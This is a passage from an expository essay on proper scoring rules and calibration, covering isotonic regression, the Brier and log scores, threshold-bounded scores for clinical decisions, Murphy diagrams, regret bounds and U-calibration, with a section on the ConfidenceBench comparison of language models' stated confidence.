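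The number of bins can greatly change the result. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, against observed frequencies using 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three drastically different plots from the same data. They also note that with a fixed number of bins, the estimate generally stays biased no matter how much data one collects.

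Their alternative is isotonic regression, which fits the frequencies under one assumption, that a higher forecast never goes with a lower frequency. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it as follows:

1. Sort the cases by forecast and treat each outcome as its own block.
2. Wherever a block has a higher frequency than the next one, merge the two and take their joint frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.

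Suppose the forecasts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the two merge into a block with frequency 0.5, and the fitted frequencies are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The blocks act as bins whose boundaries depend on the data. The calibration error is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the fitted frequencies, which for the Brier score is 0.158 − 0.100 = 0.058.

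This works with any proper rule. Given the assumption, the same fitted frequencies are the best possible for every such rule, so an evaluator can fit the curve once and compute the Brier and log versions from it. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, isotonic regression estimated the true frequencies more accurately than every binning scheme they tried, at every sample size.

On the Niamey data, the split changes how one forecast compares with the others. The ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which the paper calls world-leading, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always giving the base rate. But 0.066 of the ensemble's score was calibration error. After relabeling, its score would be 0.200, better than two of its three competitors, both of which had beaten it on the raw score. A user would therefore prefer the ensemble to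 those two only if they could recalibrate the forecasts.

Isotonic regression has biases of its own. Its estimate can never be negative, which Dimitriadis and colleagues count as an advantage, but this means that chance always pushes the estimate upward. If all five probabilities in the example above were exactly right, their expected Brier score would be 0.182. The actual score of 0.158 therefore gives no sign of miscalibration, yet the estimated calibration error is 0.058. The estimate is also biased downward when the assumption that the event frequency never falls as the forecast rises is false. If a forecaster says 20 percent when the frequency is 40 and 40 percent when it is 20, the true Brier calibration error is 0.04, but the algorithm merges both groups at 30 percent and estimates only 0.03.

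Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the frequencies on one set of cases and measuring the divergence on another. This removes the fitted curve's advantage of being scored on the outcomes it was fitted to, but each step has fewer cases, and errors in the curve still show up as miscalibration. I doubt that a few hundred cases are enough for any of these methods to distinguish between two well-calibrated models.

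### When a forecast of 0 or 1 is wrong

With the log version, one wrong forecast of 0 or 1 also makes the whole average infinite. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, found this in a contest to forecast solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193, but its log score was infinite, compared with 0.587 for Dublin.

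All of that infinite loss is calibration error, since the fitted frequencies never give probability 0 to an outcome in the data used to fit them. Binning can hide this error. If the wrong forecast of 0 shares a bin with several forecasts of 4 percent, the bin's average forecast is above 0, so the binned log calibration error is finite and the two parts no longer add up to the total. Testing an isotonic fit on fresh cases can instead make the recalibrated forecast's loss infinite, because the fit's lowest block often has a frequency of exactly 0 and a single positive case there is enough.

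Evaluators usually limit the loss, and the method they use determines whether the scoring rule stays proper. Verma and colleagues, whose theory requires a bounded loss, suggest capping the penalty at some maximum M, which makes the rule improper. For example, if the cap is 4.6, the penalty when an event forecast at 1 percent happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is below about 2.7 percent does best by reporting 0. If evaluators instead raise forecasts below 1 percent to 1 percent and lower those above 99 percent to 99 percent before scoring, the rule stays proper but is no longer strictly proper.

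The log score then depends on the limit. In a test of 200 questions, one wrong forecast of 0 adds 0.07 to the average log score if the limit is one in a million, and 0.17 if it is one in 10^15. The Brier score needs no limit, because the same mistake adds at most 0.005.

### ConfidenceBench

Language models often state their confidence as a round number, including 100 percent, which makes the log score awkward for grading them. Recent evaluations increasingly use the Brier score instead of ECE. In ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *Confidence Bench*, July 2026), for example, 15 models answer 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each, and give a probability from 0 to 100 that each answer is correct. Some questions, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, can be answered only by someone who was there.

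The paper prefers the Brier score because it needs no bins and is proper. Being proper matters less for the test itself, since the prompt does not include any information about how the models' confidence will be scored. It would matter more if developers started training against the benchmark.

The paper compares every model with a baseline of 0.1875. This is the expected score from guessing at random among four options and stating 25 percent:

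0.25 · (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 · (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875.

The guesser is perfectly calibrated, so its whole score of 0.1875 is refinement. Five of the 15 models scored worse, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues take as a sign of poor calibration. That is right for the worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 with an ECE of 0.344. The average squared gap is at least the square of the average gap, so at least 0.118 of its score is calibration error.

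In general, though, the baseline is a poor test, because the event being forecast is "my answer is correct" and its base rate differs from model to model. A model that got half the questions right, far more than the guesser, and always stated 50 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it would score 0.25. A fairer baseline for a model with accuracy a is the score from always stating a, which is a(1 − a).

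| | Accuracy | Brier score | a(1 − a) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scores worse than the guesser but beats its own baseline, so its stated confidence carries information. The first three rows have almost the same Brier score for different reasons. Much of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score comes from being right more often. The human tester was right less often but was the best at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The tester improved on the baseline by 0.103, compared with 0.040 for Gemini.

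ECE ranks the human first and Gemini, which ties for first on the Brier score, seventh of 16. Neither ranking is reliable near the top. If a perfectly calibrated respondent answered 200 questions, with 20 in each of ten bins and accuracy around 90 percent, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.05. The human's 0.053 is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, and much of the ECE of the others near the top may also be noise.

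### Is the Brier score a calibration metric?

ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that a lower Brier score indicates better calibration. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise lists the Brier score among calibration metrics, with 0 for perfect calibration, while acknowledging that it mixes calibration with accuracy.

The claim is false if taken literally, as the example of the two rain forecasters showed. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives further examples from simulated medical data. Perfectly calibrated forecasts of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were 10 percentage points too high for everyone got a better score, 0.064, because osteoporosis is rarer and easier to predict.

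Comparing models on the same cases doesn't remove the problem. In another of Hoessly's simulations, patients' true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and perfect forecasts scored 0.166. Adding 0.1 to every forecast raised the score to 0.176, and so did randomly adding or subtracting 0.1. The first change makes the forecasts miscalibrated, but subtracting 0.1 would fix nearly all of that. The second leaves them almost perfectly calibrated, because a forecast of 40 percent covers equal numbers of patients with true risks of 30 and 50 percent. Its extra loss comes from reduced refinement, which relabeling the forecasts can't recover.

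If someone relabels a model's forecasts without merging any that were distinct, and scores both versions on the same cases, refinement stays the same, so any change in the Brier score is a change in calibration error. The same holds for the log score. The total score can therefore measure changes in calibration in before-and-after tests of recalibration, but not differences in calibration between models, such as those compared in ConfidenceBench. In those comparisons, the Brier score is a reasonable measure of how useful the stated confidence is overall, but it shouldn't be called "calibration". Dimitriadis and colleagues propose comparing models by plotting each one's calibration error against its ability to discriminate, with lines joining the points that have equal total scores.

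## Choosing a score when the range of thresholds is roughly known

A developer who does not know the users' exact thresholds may still know roughly where they lie. Few doctors would wait until a skin lesion was 60 percent likely to be malignant before ordering a biopsy, yet the Brier score gives two fifths of its weight to thresholds above 60 percent. The developer can drop those thresholds from the score or give them less weight. The developer can also compare the models at each threshold without combining the results into one score.

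### When the Brier score picks the wrong test

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) imagine surgeons deciding whether to remove lymph nodes from cancer patients. In 20 percent of the patients, the cancer has spread to the nodes. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes does relatively little harm. One test detects the spread in 95 percent of the patients who have it but clears only 50 percent of the others. A second test detects it in 50 percent and clears 95 percent of the others.

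The surgeons should clearly use the first, more sensitive test. But if a positive result counts as a forecast of 1 and a negative result as a forecast of 0, its Brier score is 0.41, worse than the more specific test's 0.14. Replacing the 0s and 1s with the actual frequency of disease after each result brings the scores closer, to 0.139 and 0.117, but the more specific test still scores better. Assel and colleagues find a similar problem with miscalibrated models. A model that overestimates everyone's risk has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates it (0.171 against 0.154), although these surgeons would prefer an overestimate.

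They recommend a measure called net benefit, which requires a threshold c:

net benefit = share of patients correctly treated − share needlessly treated · c/(1 − c).

At a threshold of 5 percent, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the specific test 0.098. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, later made the same argument against the F score, a popular combination of precision and recall.

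Assel and colleagues blame the Brier score's dependence on prevalence. Most patients in the example have no spread, so a test with many false alarms scores badly even if those alarms do little harm. Flores and colleagues recast this as an objection about thresholds, because the Brier score averages over some that no clinician would consider. They show that net benefit at threshold c equals π − L/(1 − c), where π is the prevalence and L is the user's loss. Net benefit and the user's loss therefore rank models identically at any one threshold, and the dispute is only about which thresholds to count.

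The surgical example supports their reading. With a loss of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, the average loss per patient is

0.40c + 0.01(1 − c) for the sensitive test,

0.04c + 0.10(1 − c) for the specific test.

The two tests perform equally well at c = 0.2. The sensitive test is better for surgeons with thresholds below that, and the specific test is better for those above it. The Brier score gives four fifths of its weight to the higher thresholds. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible interval, here 5 to 20 percent.

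| | Brier score | Average loss, thresholds from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.059 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.093 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.100 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.175 |

Clinicians choose the interval by asking how low a threshold can go before the harm of treatment outweighs any realistic benefit, and how high it can go before no patient would demand that much certainty. Flores and colleagues cite Adams and Hand's 1999 observation that experts can rarely state an exact ratio of costs but can often give bounds.

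One could also average net benefit over the interval. Flores and colleagues advise against this because net benefit gives every correctly treated patient the same value, even when patients disagree about how bad the side effects are. Averaging net benefit multiplies the weight at threshold c by 1/(1 − c). This factor rises only from 1.05 to 1.25 between thresholds of 5 and 20 percent, so the choice of average hardly matters there. Between 80 and 95 percent it rises from 5 to 20, and the two averages could easily lead to different conclusions.

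### Clipping the forecasts

To restrict the Brier score to thresholds between a and b, keep its weight of 2 inside the interval and set it to 0 outside. Let t be the clipped forecast, which equals q if q lies in the interval, a if q is lower and b if q is higher. Adding up the users' losses gives

S(q, 0) = ∫ 2c dc, for c from a to t, = t² − a²,

S(q, 1) = ∫ 2(1 − c) dc, for c from t to b, = (1 − t)² − (1 − b)².

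The evaluator clips the forecast to the interval, computes the ordinary Brier score, and subtracts the score a perfect forecast would get after the same clipping. With an interval of 5 to 20 percent, a forecast of 60 percent counts as 20 percent. If the event happens, the loss is 0, because every user with a threshold in the interval was right to act. If it does not happen, the loss is 0.20² − 0.05² = 0.0375.

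Dividing this total by 2(b − a) gives the average loss of users spread evenly over the interval, which is 0.125 in the second case. The formula in Flores and colleagues divides by b − a alone, so it omits the factor of 2, as does their formula for the full range.

For the log score, the weight inside the interval is 1/(c(1 − c)), and the same steps give

S(q, 0) = ln(1 − a) − ln(1 − t),

S(q, 1) = ln b − ln t.

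Dividing by the difference between the log-odds of b and of a gives the average loss of users spread evenly over log-odds. Neither expression can be negative, since t lies between a and b. Flores and colleagues print the formula with its two terms in the opposite order, which makes every loss negative. The error comes from their proof, which gives the slope of ln(1 − x) as 1/(1 − x) when it is −1/(1 − x). Anyone who programmed the printed formula and picked the model with the lowest score would pick the worst one. The scores they report are positive, so their own calculations presumably have the right sign.

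The bounded log score is always finite. With a threshold interval of 5 to 20 percent, a forecast of 0 for an event that happens receives a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.39.

Even when the range of thresholds is known, the choice between the two rules can change which option has the lower average loss. In the surgical example, the specific test has a lower average loss than treating everyone if thresholds are spread evenly over probabilities, but a higher one (0.093 against 0.088) if they are spread evenly over log-odds, because the log weights are larger at the lower end of the interval. The choice matters less when the interval is narrow. The log weight is 3.4 times as large at 5 percent as at 20 percent, but only 1.8 times as large at 1.66 percent as at 3 percent.

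Clipping also works for forecasts of quantities such as wind speed. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a guide to the scoringrules software library, suggests raising every value below a chosen level to that level, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then scoring as usual. This evaluates forecasts only above that level.

### What clipping gives up

A bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives no weight to thresholds outside the interval. If the interval runs from 5 to 20 percent and the true probability is 1 percent, every forecast from 0 to 5 percent gets the same expected score.

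A forecaster who distinguishes risks of 1 in 1,000 from risks of 1 in 30 therefore gets the same score as one who calls both zero. If a new clinic buys the model and uses a threshold of 1 percent, the developer has no evidence about how well the model will do there.

A bounded score is also a poor training loss by itself. If the interval ends at 3 percent and an untrained model gives every patient a probability of 50 percent, the slope of the score is zero for every patient, so gradient descent cannot update the model. Flores and colleagues intend their scores for evaluating finished models, where this problem does not arise. For training, one could add a small multiple of the ordinary Brier score. The sum is strictly proper because every threshold gets some weight, and most of the weight can still fall inside the interval.

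### Breast cancer and tamoxifen

Doctors prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer in women whose estimated risk is high enough, but they disagree on the threshold. The historical threshold is 1.66 percent, the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3 percent, and 2 percent is common in the literature. Using 1.66 percent implies that a missed cancer is 59 times as bad as a needless treatment, while using 3 percent implies that it is 32 times as bad.

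Flores and colleagues compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Two were logistic regressions from earlier work by Yang and colleagues, one with breast density as a predictor and one without. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Flores and colleagues modified one of the XGBoost models to use an internal decision threshold of 2 percent during training.

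| | AUC | Brier score | Log score | Bounded Brier | Bounded log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, no density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The modified model has by far the worst Brier and log scores over the full range, but for thresholds from 1.66 to 3 percent its loss is about a fifth lower than the other models' losses. Flores and colleagues report that this ranking holds under moderate changes to the bounds.

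The bounded figures are so small that they make sense only as totals over the interval, not as averages. On that reading, prescribing tamoxifen to every woman would give a bounded Brier score of at most 0.000624 and a bounded log score of at most 0.0137. For the doctors in question, the three ordinary models therefore did worse than treating everyone without a model, and their ordinary Brier scores did not show this. The modified model did better than treating everyone, but not by much.

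The same case shows the danger of a bounded score. The modified model's losses rise steeply at higher thresholds, which suggests that many of its forecasts are much too high. A hospital that used those forecasts to decide on something more drastic than tamoxifen, with a threshold of 20 percent, could do a lot of needless harm. A developer who selects a model with a bounded score should tell buyers which thresholds the score covered.

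### Reducing the weight instead of removing it

Merkle and Steyvers advise choosing a rule to suit the forecasting domain and the people who will use the forecasts. They use the beta family, which keeps some weight on every threshold and has two parameters, α and β, that set how the weight is spread. The average threshold is α/(α + β), and raising both parameters in proportion expresses more certainty about it. For a threshold of about 25 percent, someone quite unsure could use α = 1 and β = 3, while someone nearly certain could use α = 30 and β = 90.

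These rules are strictly proper, but with large parameters they differ only slightly from a bounded score. Merkle and Steyvers point out that under the rule with α = 30 and β = 90, a forecaster who always says 85 percent and one who always says 50 percent get practically the same score. They call such a rule "practically non-strict".

Merkle and Steyvers took their data from a website where more than 1,000 members of the public forecast over 200 world events. The volunteers chose their own questions and few answered the same ones, so the comparison described earlier had only ten forecasters and 21 questions. Merkle and Steyvers ranked the ten under the Brier score, the log score, and a rule with α = 9 and β = 3, whose weight peaks at a threshold of 80 percent. The ranking under this third rule had a correlation of 0.81 with the Brier ranking and 0.31 with the log ranking. But the forecaster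 who came first under it was only sixth under the Brier score. Across the whole family, rankings differed more from the Brier ranking as the gap between α and β grew.

Some of this movement may be noise. The third rule put all ten scores between 0.04 and 0.16, and Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge that forecasters may swap ranks more easily when their scores are close. But unequal weights did suit these events. The researchers coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict or the fall of a leader, and people usually care more about being warned of such changes than about being told that nothing will happen.

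### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

An evaluator can also avoid choosing weights by plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold from 0 to 1, as Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) recommend in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*. This plot is called a Murphy diagram. The area under each forecaster's curve is half that forecaster's Brier score.

If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first dominates the second and scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule, because each rule is a weighted sum of the curve's heights. The gap between the two curves is linear between neighboring probabilities stated by either forecaster, so we can check for dominance on real data by comparing the curves only at each stated probability and just below it.

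Ehm and colleagues applied the check to artificial data that Merkle and Steyvers published to mimic their ten forecasters. Only three of the 45 pairs showed dominance. Forecaster 3 dominated forecasters 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 dominated forecaster 10. In the other 42 pairs, each forecaster scores better than the other under some proper rule, which explains why the rankings changed so much. Forecaster 3 was the best over a wide range of thresholds, but four others were each the sole best at some thresholds, including forecaster 9 between 2 and 4 percent.

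Dominance is more common when one forecaster has much better information. Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of US recession forecasts covering 186 quarters, one from a survey of professional economists and one from a statistical model based on interest rates. The economists had the lower average loss at every threshold. They had data from within the current quarter, which was not available to the model.

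A lower curve in the sample may still be due to chance. Ehm and colleagues draw a 95 percent confidence band around the difference between two curves, and in the recession example the band excludes zero only at low thresholds. The data are therefore good evidence that the economists were better for users with low thresholds, but are only compatible with the economists being better for everyone else.

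The bands treat each threshold separately, which makes isolated differences look more convincing than they are. With 20 independent thresholds tested at the 5 percent level, two equally good forecasters would show at least one "significant" difference 64 percent of the time. Neighboring thresholds share many of the same decisions, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5 percent. A joint test has to allow for this. *Forecasting and Backtesting Gradient Allocations of Expected Shortfall* (2024), which uses Murphy diagrams for forecasts of financial risk, points to dominance tests by Ziegel and colleagues as a more advanced option.

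When thresholds are roughly known, one test only has to dominate another within the plausible interval to be preferred. In the surgical example, the sensitive test is at least as good as the specific one at every threshold from 5 to 20 percent, though not over the full range. It would rank first under any weighting of thresholds within that interval, so there is no need to choose between the bounded Brier and log scores.

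### When the curves cross

If two curves cross, the evaluator should first check whether the crossing could be due to chance. Ehm and colleagues compared two surveys' forecasts of US inflation over 129 quarters, where the threshold is an inflation rate rather than a probability. The professional forecasters did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts had better matched the high inflation before 1992. But the confidence band for the difference in scores included zero at every threshold, so the data do not show that either survey was better at any threshold.

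Some crossings come from miscalibration, and recalibrating the forecasts can remove them. The forecaster who reads the barometer says 15 or 60 percent when the true frequencies are 10 and 50 percent. She has a lower loss than the forecaster who always says 30 percent at thresholds between 15 and 50 percent, but a higher loss between 50 and 60 percent. Replacing her forecasts with the true frequencies makes her loss no higher than the other forecaster's at every threshold.

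If the curves still cross, the crossing point reduces the choice of a scoring rule to a simpler question. The curves for the two surgical tests cross at 20 percent, so the surgeons only need to decide whether missing a spread cancer is more than four times as bad as removing lymph nodes needlessly. They can probably answer that with confidence even if they could never agree on an exact threshold.

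Sometimes the curves cross inside the plausible interval, with users on both sides of the crossing. The curves for the specific test and for treating everyone, for example, cross at 11.6 percent. It is then best to offer both options and let each user pick the one that is better at their own threshold. This takes little extra work when the options are two models that already exist. If the developer can release only one, some users will get the option that is worse at their threshold, and the developer has to decide how much weight each threshold deserves. It is best to fix those weights and the interval before looking at the curves, because someone who has already seen where they cross can move a bound to favor either model.

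## Guarantees that hold for every user

A developer can limit what users lose without knowing anything about their thresholds. If every user's stakes are bounded, a small excess Brier score limits each user's average regret. If stakes can grow very large at extreme thresholds, the log score protects populations of users, though not individuals, in a way that the Brier score cannot.

### Users with bounded stakes

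If a user's losses from a false alarm and a miss add up to 1, her regret is |p − c| when her threshold c lies between the true probability p and the forecast q, and 0 otherwise. The largest regret any such user can have is |p − q|, which occurs when her threshold is right next to the forecast.

Over many cases, her average regret is therefore at most the average of |p − q|. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so

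average regret ≤ average of |p − q| ≤ √(average of (p − q)²).

The expression under the root is the average Brier divergence, the amount by which the model's expected Brier score exceeds that of perfect forecasts. If this excess is 0.0025, no such user loses more than 0.05 per decision on average, or $5 if each decision has $100 at stake.

The worst-off user can lose far more than the average one. If the forecast is 30 percent and the true probability is 35 percent, a user whose threshold is 30 percent loses 0.05. Users spread evenly over all thresholds lose 0.00125 on average, a fortieth as much.

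The bound assumes that the user acts on the forecast alone and takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true. Her threshold may change from case to case. The bound also extends to users with more than two actions, as long as their payoffs stay between 0 and 1, although the limit doubles. The proof compares the action that is best at p with the action she takes at q. The first action's expected advantage over the second is a straight line in the probability of the event. At q the advantage is zero or negative, since she prefers the second action there. At p it equals her regret. The slope of the line is the advantage if the event happens minus the advantage if it does not. Both advantages lie between −1 and 1, so the slope is at most 2 in absolute value and the regret is at most 2|p − q|.

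Measuring the excess score is harder, because nobody observes the true probability p. A model with a Brier score of 0.16 might be perfect, with the whole score due to real uncertainty in the outcomes, or its predictions might have a root-mean-square error of up to 0.4. Testing two models on the same cases shows the difference between their excess scores but not the size of either.

An evaluator can estimate a weaker guarantee by replacing p with f, the frequency of the event after each forecast. The same steps then limit what a user loses by taking the forecasts at face value instead of learning how often the event follows each one. *Proper Calibeating* proves this for any number of outcomes. If a proper rule's losses vary by no more than a constant M, the calibration error under that rule is at most M times the square root of the Brier calibration error. For example, the European rain forecasts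 for Niamey had an estimated Brier calibration error of 0.066, so a user with stakes of 1 who trusted them could have lost up to 0.26 more per decision than someone who had recalibrated them. The estimate excludes losses that occur because the model ignores useful information.

### Comparing threshold weights

The log score also limits the regret of users with bounded stakes, and a comparison of threshold weights shows by how much. Suppose that some rule's weight never exceeds K times the log score's weight, so that

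w(c) ≤ K / (c(1 − c)) at every threshold c.

Every divergence is a weighted sum of the same regrets, so this rule's divergence is at most K times the KL divergence.

The Brier score has a weight of 2 everywhere. Since c(1 − c) is never more than 1/4, the log score's weight is never less than 4. The Brier weight is therefore at most half the log weight, and K = 1/2 gives

(p − q)² ≤ KL/2.

Pinsker's inequality for yes-or-no events implies that the average regret of a user with stakes of 1 is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. This bound is almost exact near even odds. If the true probability is 50 percent and the forecast is 45 percent, the bound is 0.0501 and the worst-off user loses 0.05. If the true probability is 1 percent and the forecast is 0.1 percent, the bound is 0.084, but no user with stakes of 1 loses more than 0.009.

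### Painsky and Wornell's theorem

Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, proved that the KL divergence limits a whole class of divergences in this way. Their theorem applies to a loss for yes-or-no events that meets these conditions:

- It is strictly proper.
- It is zero when a forecast of 0 or 1 turns out right.
- Its penalty for missing an event, multiplied by the forecast probability of the event, approaches zero as that probability does, and likewise for a false alarm.
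- For each outcome, it is a smooth function of the forecast, with three continuous derivatives.
- For each outcome, it is convex in the forecast, meaning that its slope never falls as the forecast rises.

For any such loss,

divergence ≤ C · KL,

where C can be any number above half the loss's weight at a threshold of 0.5.

The theorem and its constant both follow from comparing weights. At a forecast of c, the slope of the loss is c · w(c) when the event does not happen and −(1 − c) · w(c) when it does. If neither slope falls as c rises, then c · w(c) never falls and (1 − c) · w(c) never rises. So c · w(c) is at most half of w(0.5) when c is below 0.5, and (1 − c) · w(c) has the same limit when c is above 0.5. The remaining factor, 1 − c or c, is at most 1, so c(1 − c) · w(c) is also at most half of w(0.5). The weight w(c) is therefore at most half of w(0.5) times the log weight, 1/(c(1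 − c)).

For the Brier score, half the weight at 0.5 is 1, so Painsky and Wornell state that (p − q)² ≤ KL. This upper bound is twice Pinsker's because it uses only convexity and the weight at one threshold.

The argument also does not require convexity. In the beta family, the ratio of a rule's weight to the log weight is c^α · (1 − c)^β, which is at most 1 when α and β are nonnegative, so all these rules have divergences no larger than the KL divergence. Hand's proposal, with α = β = 2, is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to it, but its weight is at most a sixteenth of the log weight.

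Two populations with unbounded stakes show what the theorem means for users. In both, thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first, a false alarm costs everyone 1 and the cost of a miss varies, so the weight at threshold c is 1/c. In the second, a miss costs everyone 1 and the cost of a false alarm varies, so the weight is 1/(1 − c). Adding the two gives

1/c + 1/(1 − c) = 1/(c(1 − c)),

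which is the weight of the log score. The KL divergence is therefore the total regret of the two populations together and an upper limit on the regret of either.

Painsky and Wornell conclude that the log score is a universal choice when nobody knows which measure will matter later. Any other divergence that limits the same set of divergences as the KL divergence must be at least a constant multiple of the KL divergence, because the KL divergence belongs to that set.

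This is a good reason to want a small excess log loss, but the model with the lower log loss is not always better for everyone, as the two skin-lesion models showed. The theorem is useful when a model is flexible enough, and has enough data, to bring its excess log loss close to zero, because every loss in the class is then close to its minimum too.

### Where the guarantee fails

A small squared error, by contrast, does not guarantee a small KL divergence. The log score's weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, so it eventually exceeds any multiple of the Brier score's constant weight. If the true probability is 1 percent and the forecast falls from there toward 0, the squared error never exceeds 0.0001, while the KL divergence goes to infinity. Squared error does limit the KL divergence when both true probabilities and forecasts stay away from 0 and 1. If they all lie between 1 and 99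 percent, for example, the log score's weight is at most about 101, and the KL divergence is at most about 50 times the squared error.

Some losses, such as the boosting loss, put even more weight on extreme thresholds than the log score. The boosting loss is 2√((1 − q)/q) if the event happens and 2√(q/(1 − q)) if it does not. Its weight is 1/(c(1 − c))^(3/2), so its ratio to the log weight is 1/√(c(1 − c)), which has no upper limit. Although its convexity in the log-odds of the forecast makes it convenient for training, it is not convex in the forecast itself, so it fails Painsky and Wornell's last condition. The table shows how its divergence outgrows the other two when the true probability is 1 percent.

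| Forecast | Squared error | KL divergence | Boosting divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.082 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.128 | 200 |

A single user's regret also can't be bounded by a multiple of the KL divergence, for a different reason. Her loss puts all its weight on one threshold, so it is not smooth, and no multiple of the log loss's weight is above it. Suppose the user's threshold and the forecast are both 50 percent, so she does nothing. If the truth is 51 percent, her regret is 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.0002. If the truth is 50.1 percent, her regret falls to a tenth of that, but the KL divergence falls to a hundredth. Bounding her regret therefore requires the square root from Pinsker's inequality and bounded stakes.

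If stakes are unbounded, a user can lose a great deal even when the excess log loss is small. Suppose a user loses 1 from a false alarm and 999,999 from a miss, so her threshold for acting is one in a million. If the forecast is also one in a million and the true probability is 1 percent, she does nothing and has an expected regret of 9,999. The excess log loss, which is the KL divergence, is only 0.082. The log score limits the total regret of users spread across many thresholds, and only a tiny fraction of them have thresholds as low as hers.

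### U-calibration

Every guarantee so far has compared the forecast with a true probability, but work on sequential forecasting doesn't use a true probability. Each day, a forecaster announces a probability and an outcome follows. An adversary who knows how the forecaster works may choose the outcomes. The guarantee has to hold for every sequence of outcomes, so it needs a different benchmark.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares a forecaster with one who knew the event's overall frequency, or base rate, in advance and announced it every day. For a given scoring rule, where lower scores are better, the regret is the forecaster's total score minus the base-rate forecaster's. The U-calibration error is the largest regret over all proper scoring rules with values between −1 and 1. Every user with payoffs in that range corresponds to one of those rules, so if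 the U-calibration error grows more slowly than the number of days, then in the long run no user does worse per day than by relying on the base rate.

A good Brier score does not guarantee that every user does better by following the forecasts than by ignoring them. In an example by Kleinberg and colleagues, it rains on half the days, and the forecaster always says 0 or 100 percent and is right 80 percent of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Each day, a user bets for or against rain. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, while a bet against rain wins 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. The user should therefore bet on rain whenever its probability is above 10 percent. Always betting on rain earns an average of 0.4 per day. Following the forecasts earns only 0.3, because it rains on a fifth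 of the days with a forecast of 0, and the user loses 0.9 on each of them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper scoring rule has counterexamples of this kind.

The example is consistent with the root-mean-square bound. The forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by 20 percentage points and the user's stakes are 2, so the bound allows a regret of up to 0.4 per day. The example shows that forecasts can beat the base rate on the Brier score and still be worse than the base rate for a particular user.

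Any user who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well as they would by always taking the same action. When calibration is imperfect, Kleinberg and colleagues show that a user's total regret is at most four times the total gap between forecasts and frequencies. This bound is for payoffs between −1 and 1, and the factor would be two for payoffs between 0 and 1.

Calibration is not necessary, however. Suppose again that it rains on half the days, and that the forecast is always 50 percent. If we move each day's forecast toward that day's outcome by a different amount, never more than 0.1 percentage points, each forecast occurs only once. The observed frequency for each forecast is then 0 or 1, so the calibration error rises from zero to about 0.5 per day. But every forecast is slightly closer to the outcome than before, so no proper score gets worse and no user does worse than with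 the base rate.

Since U-calibration is a weaker requirement than calibration, a forecaster can achieve it faster. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomized algorithm whose expected U-calibration error after T days is on the order of √T. This matches the best possible rate for a forecaster who knows the user's payoffs in advance, so not knowing the user worsens the guarantee by at most a constant factor. They cite a proof by Qiao and Valiant that no algorithm can guarantee a total calibration error below the order of T^0.528.

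An evaluator can bound the worst regret across all users by checking one threshold at a time, because the worst regret over all bounded rules is at most twice the worst regret over rules that put all their weight on one threshold. This works only when there are two outcomes. With more outcomes, forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error.

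### Calibration decision loss

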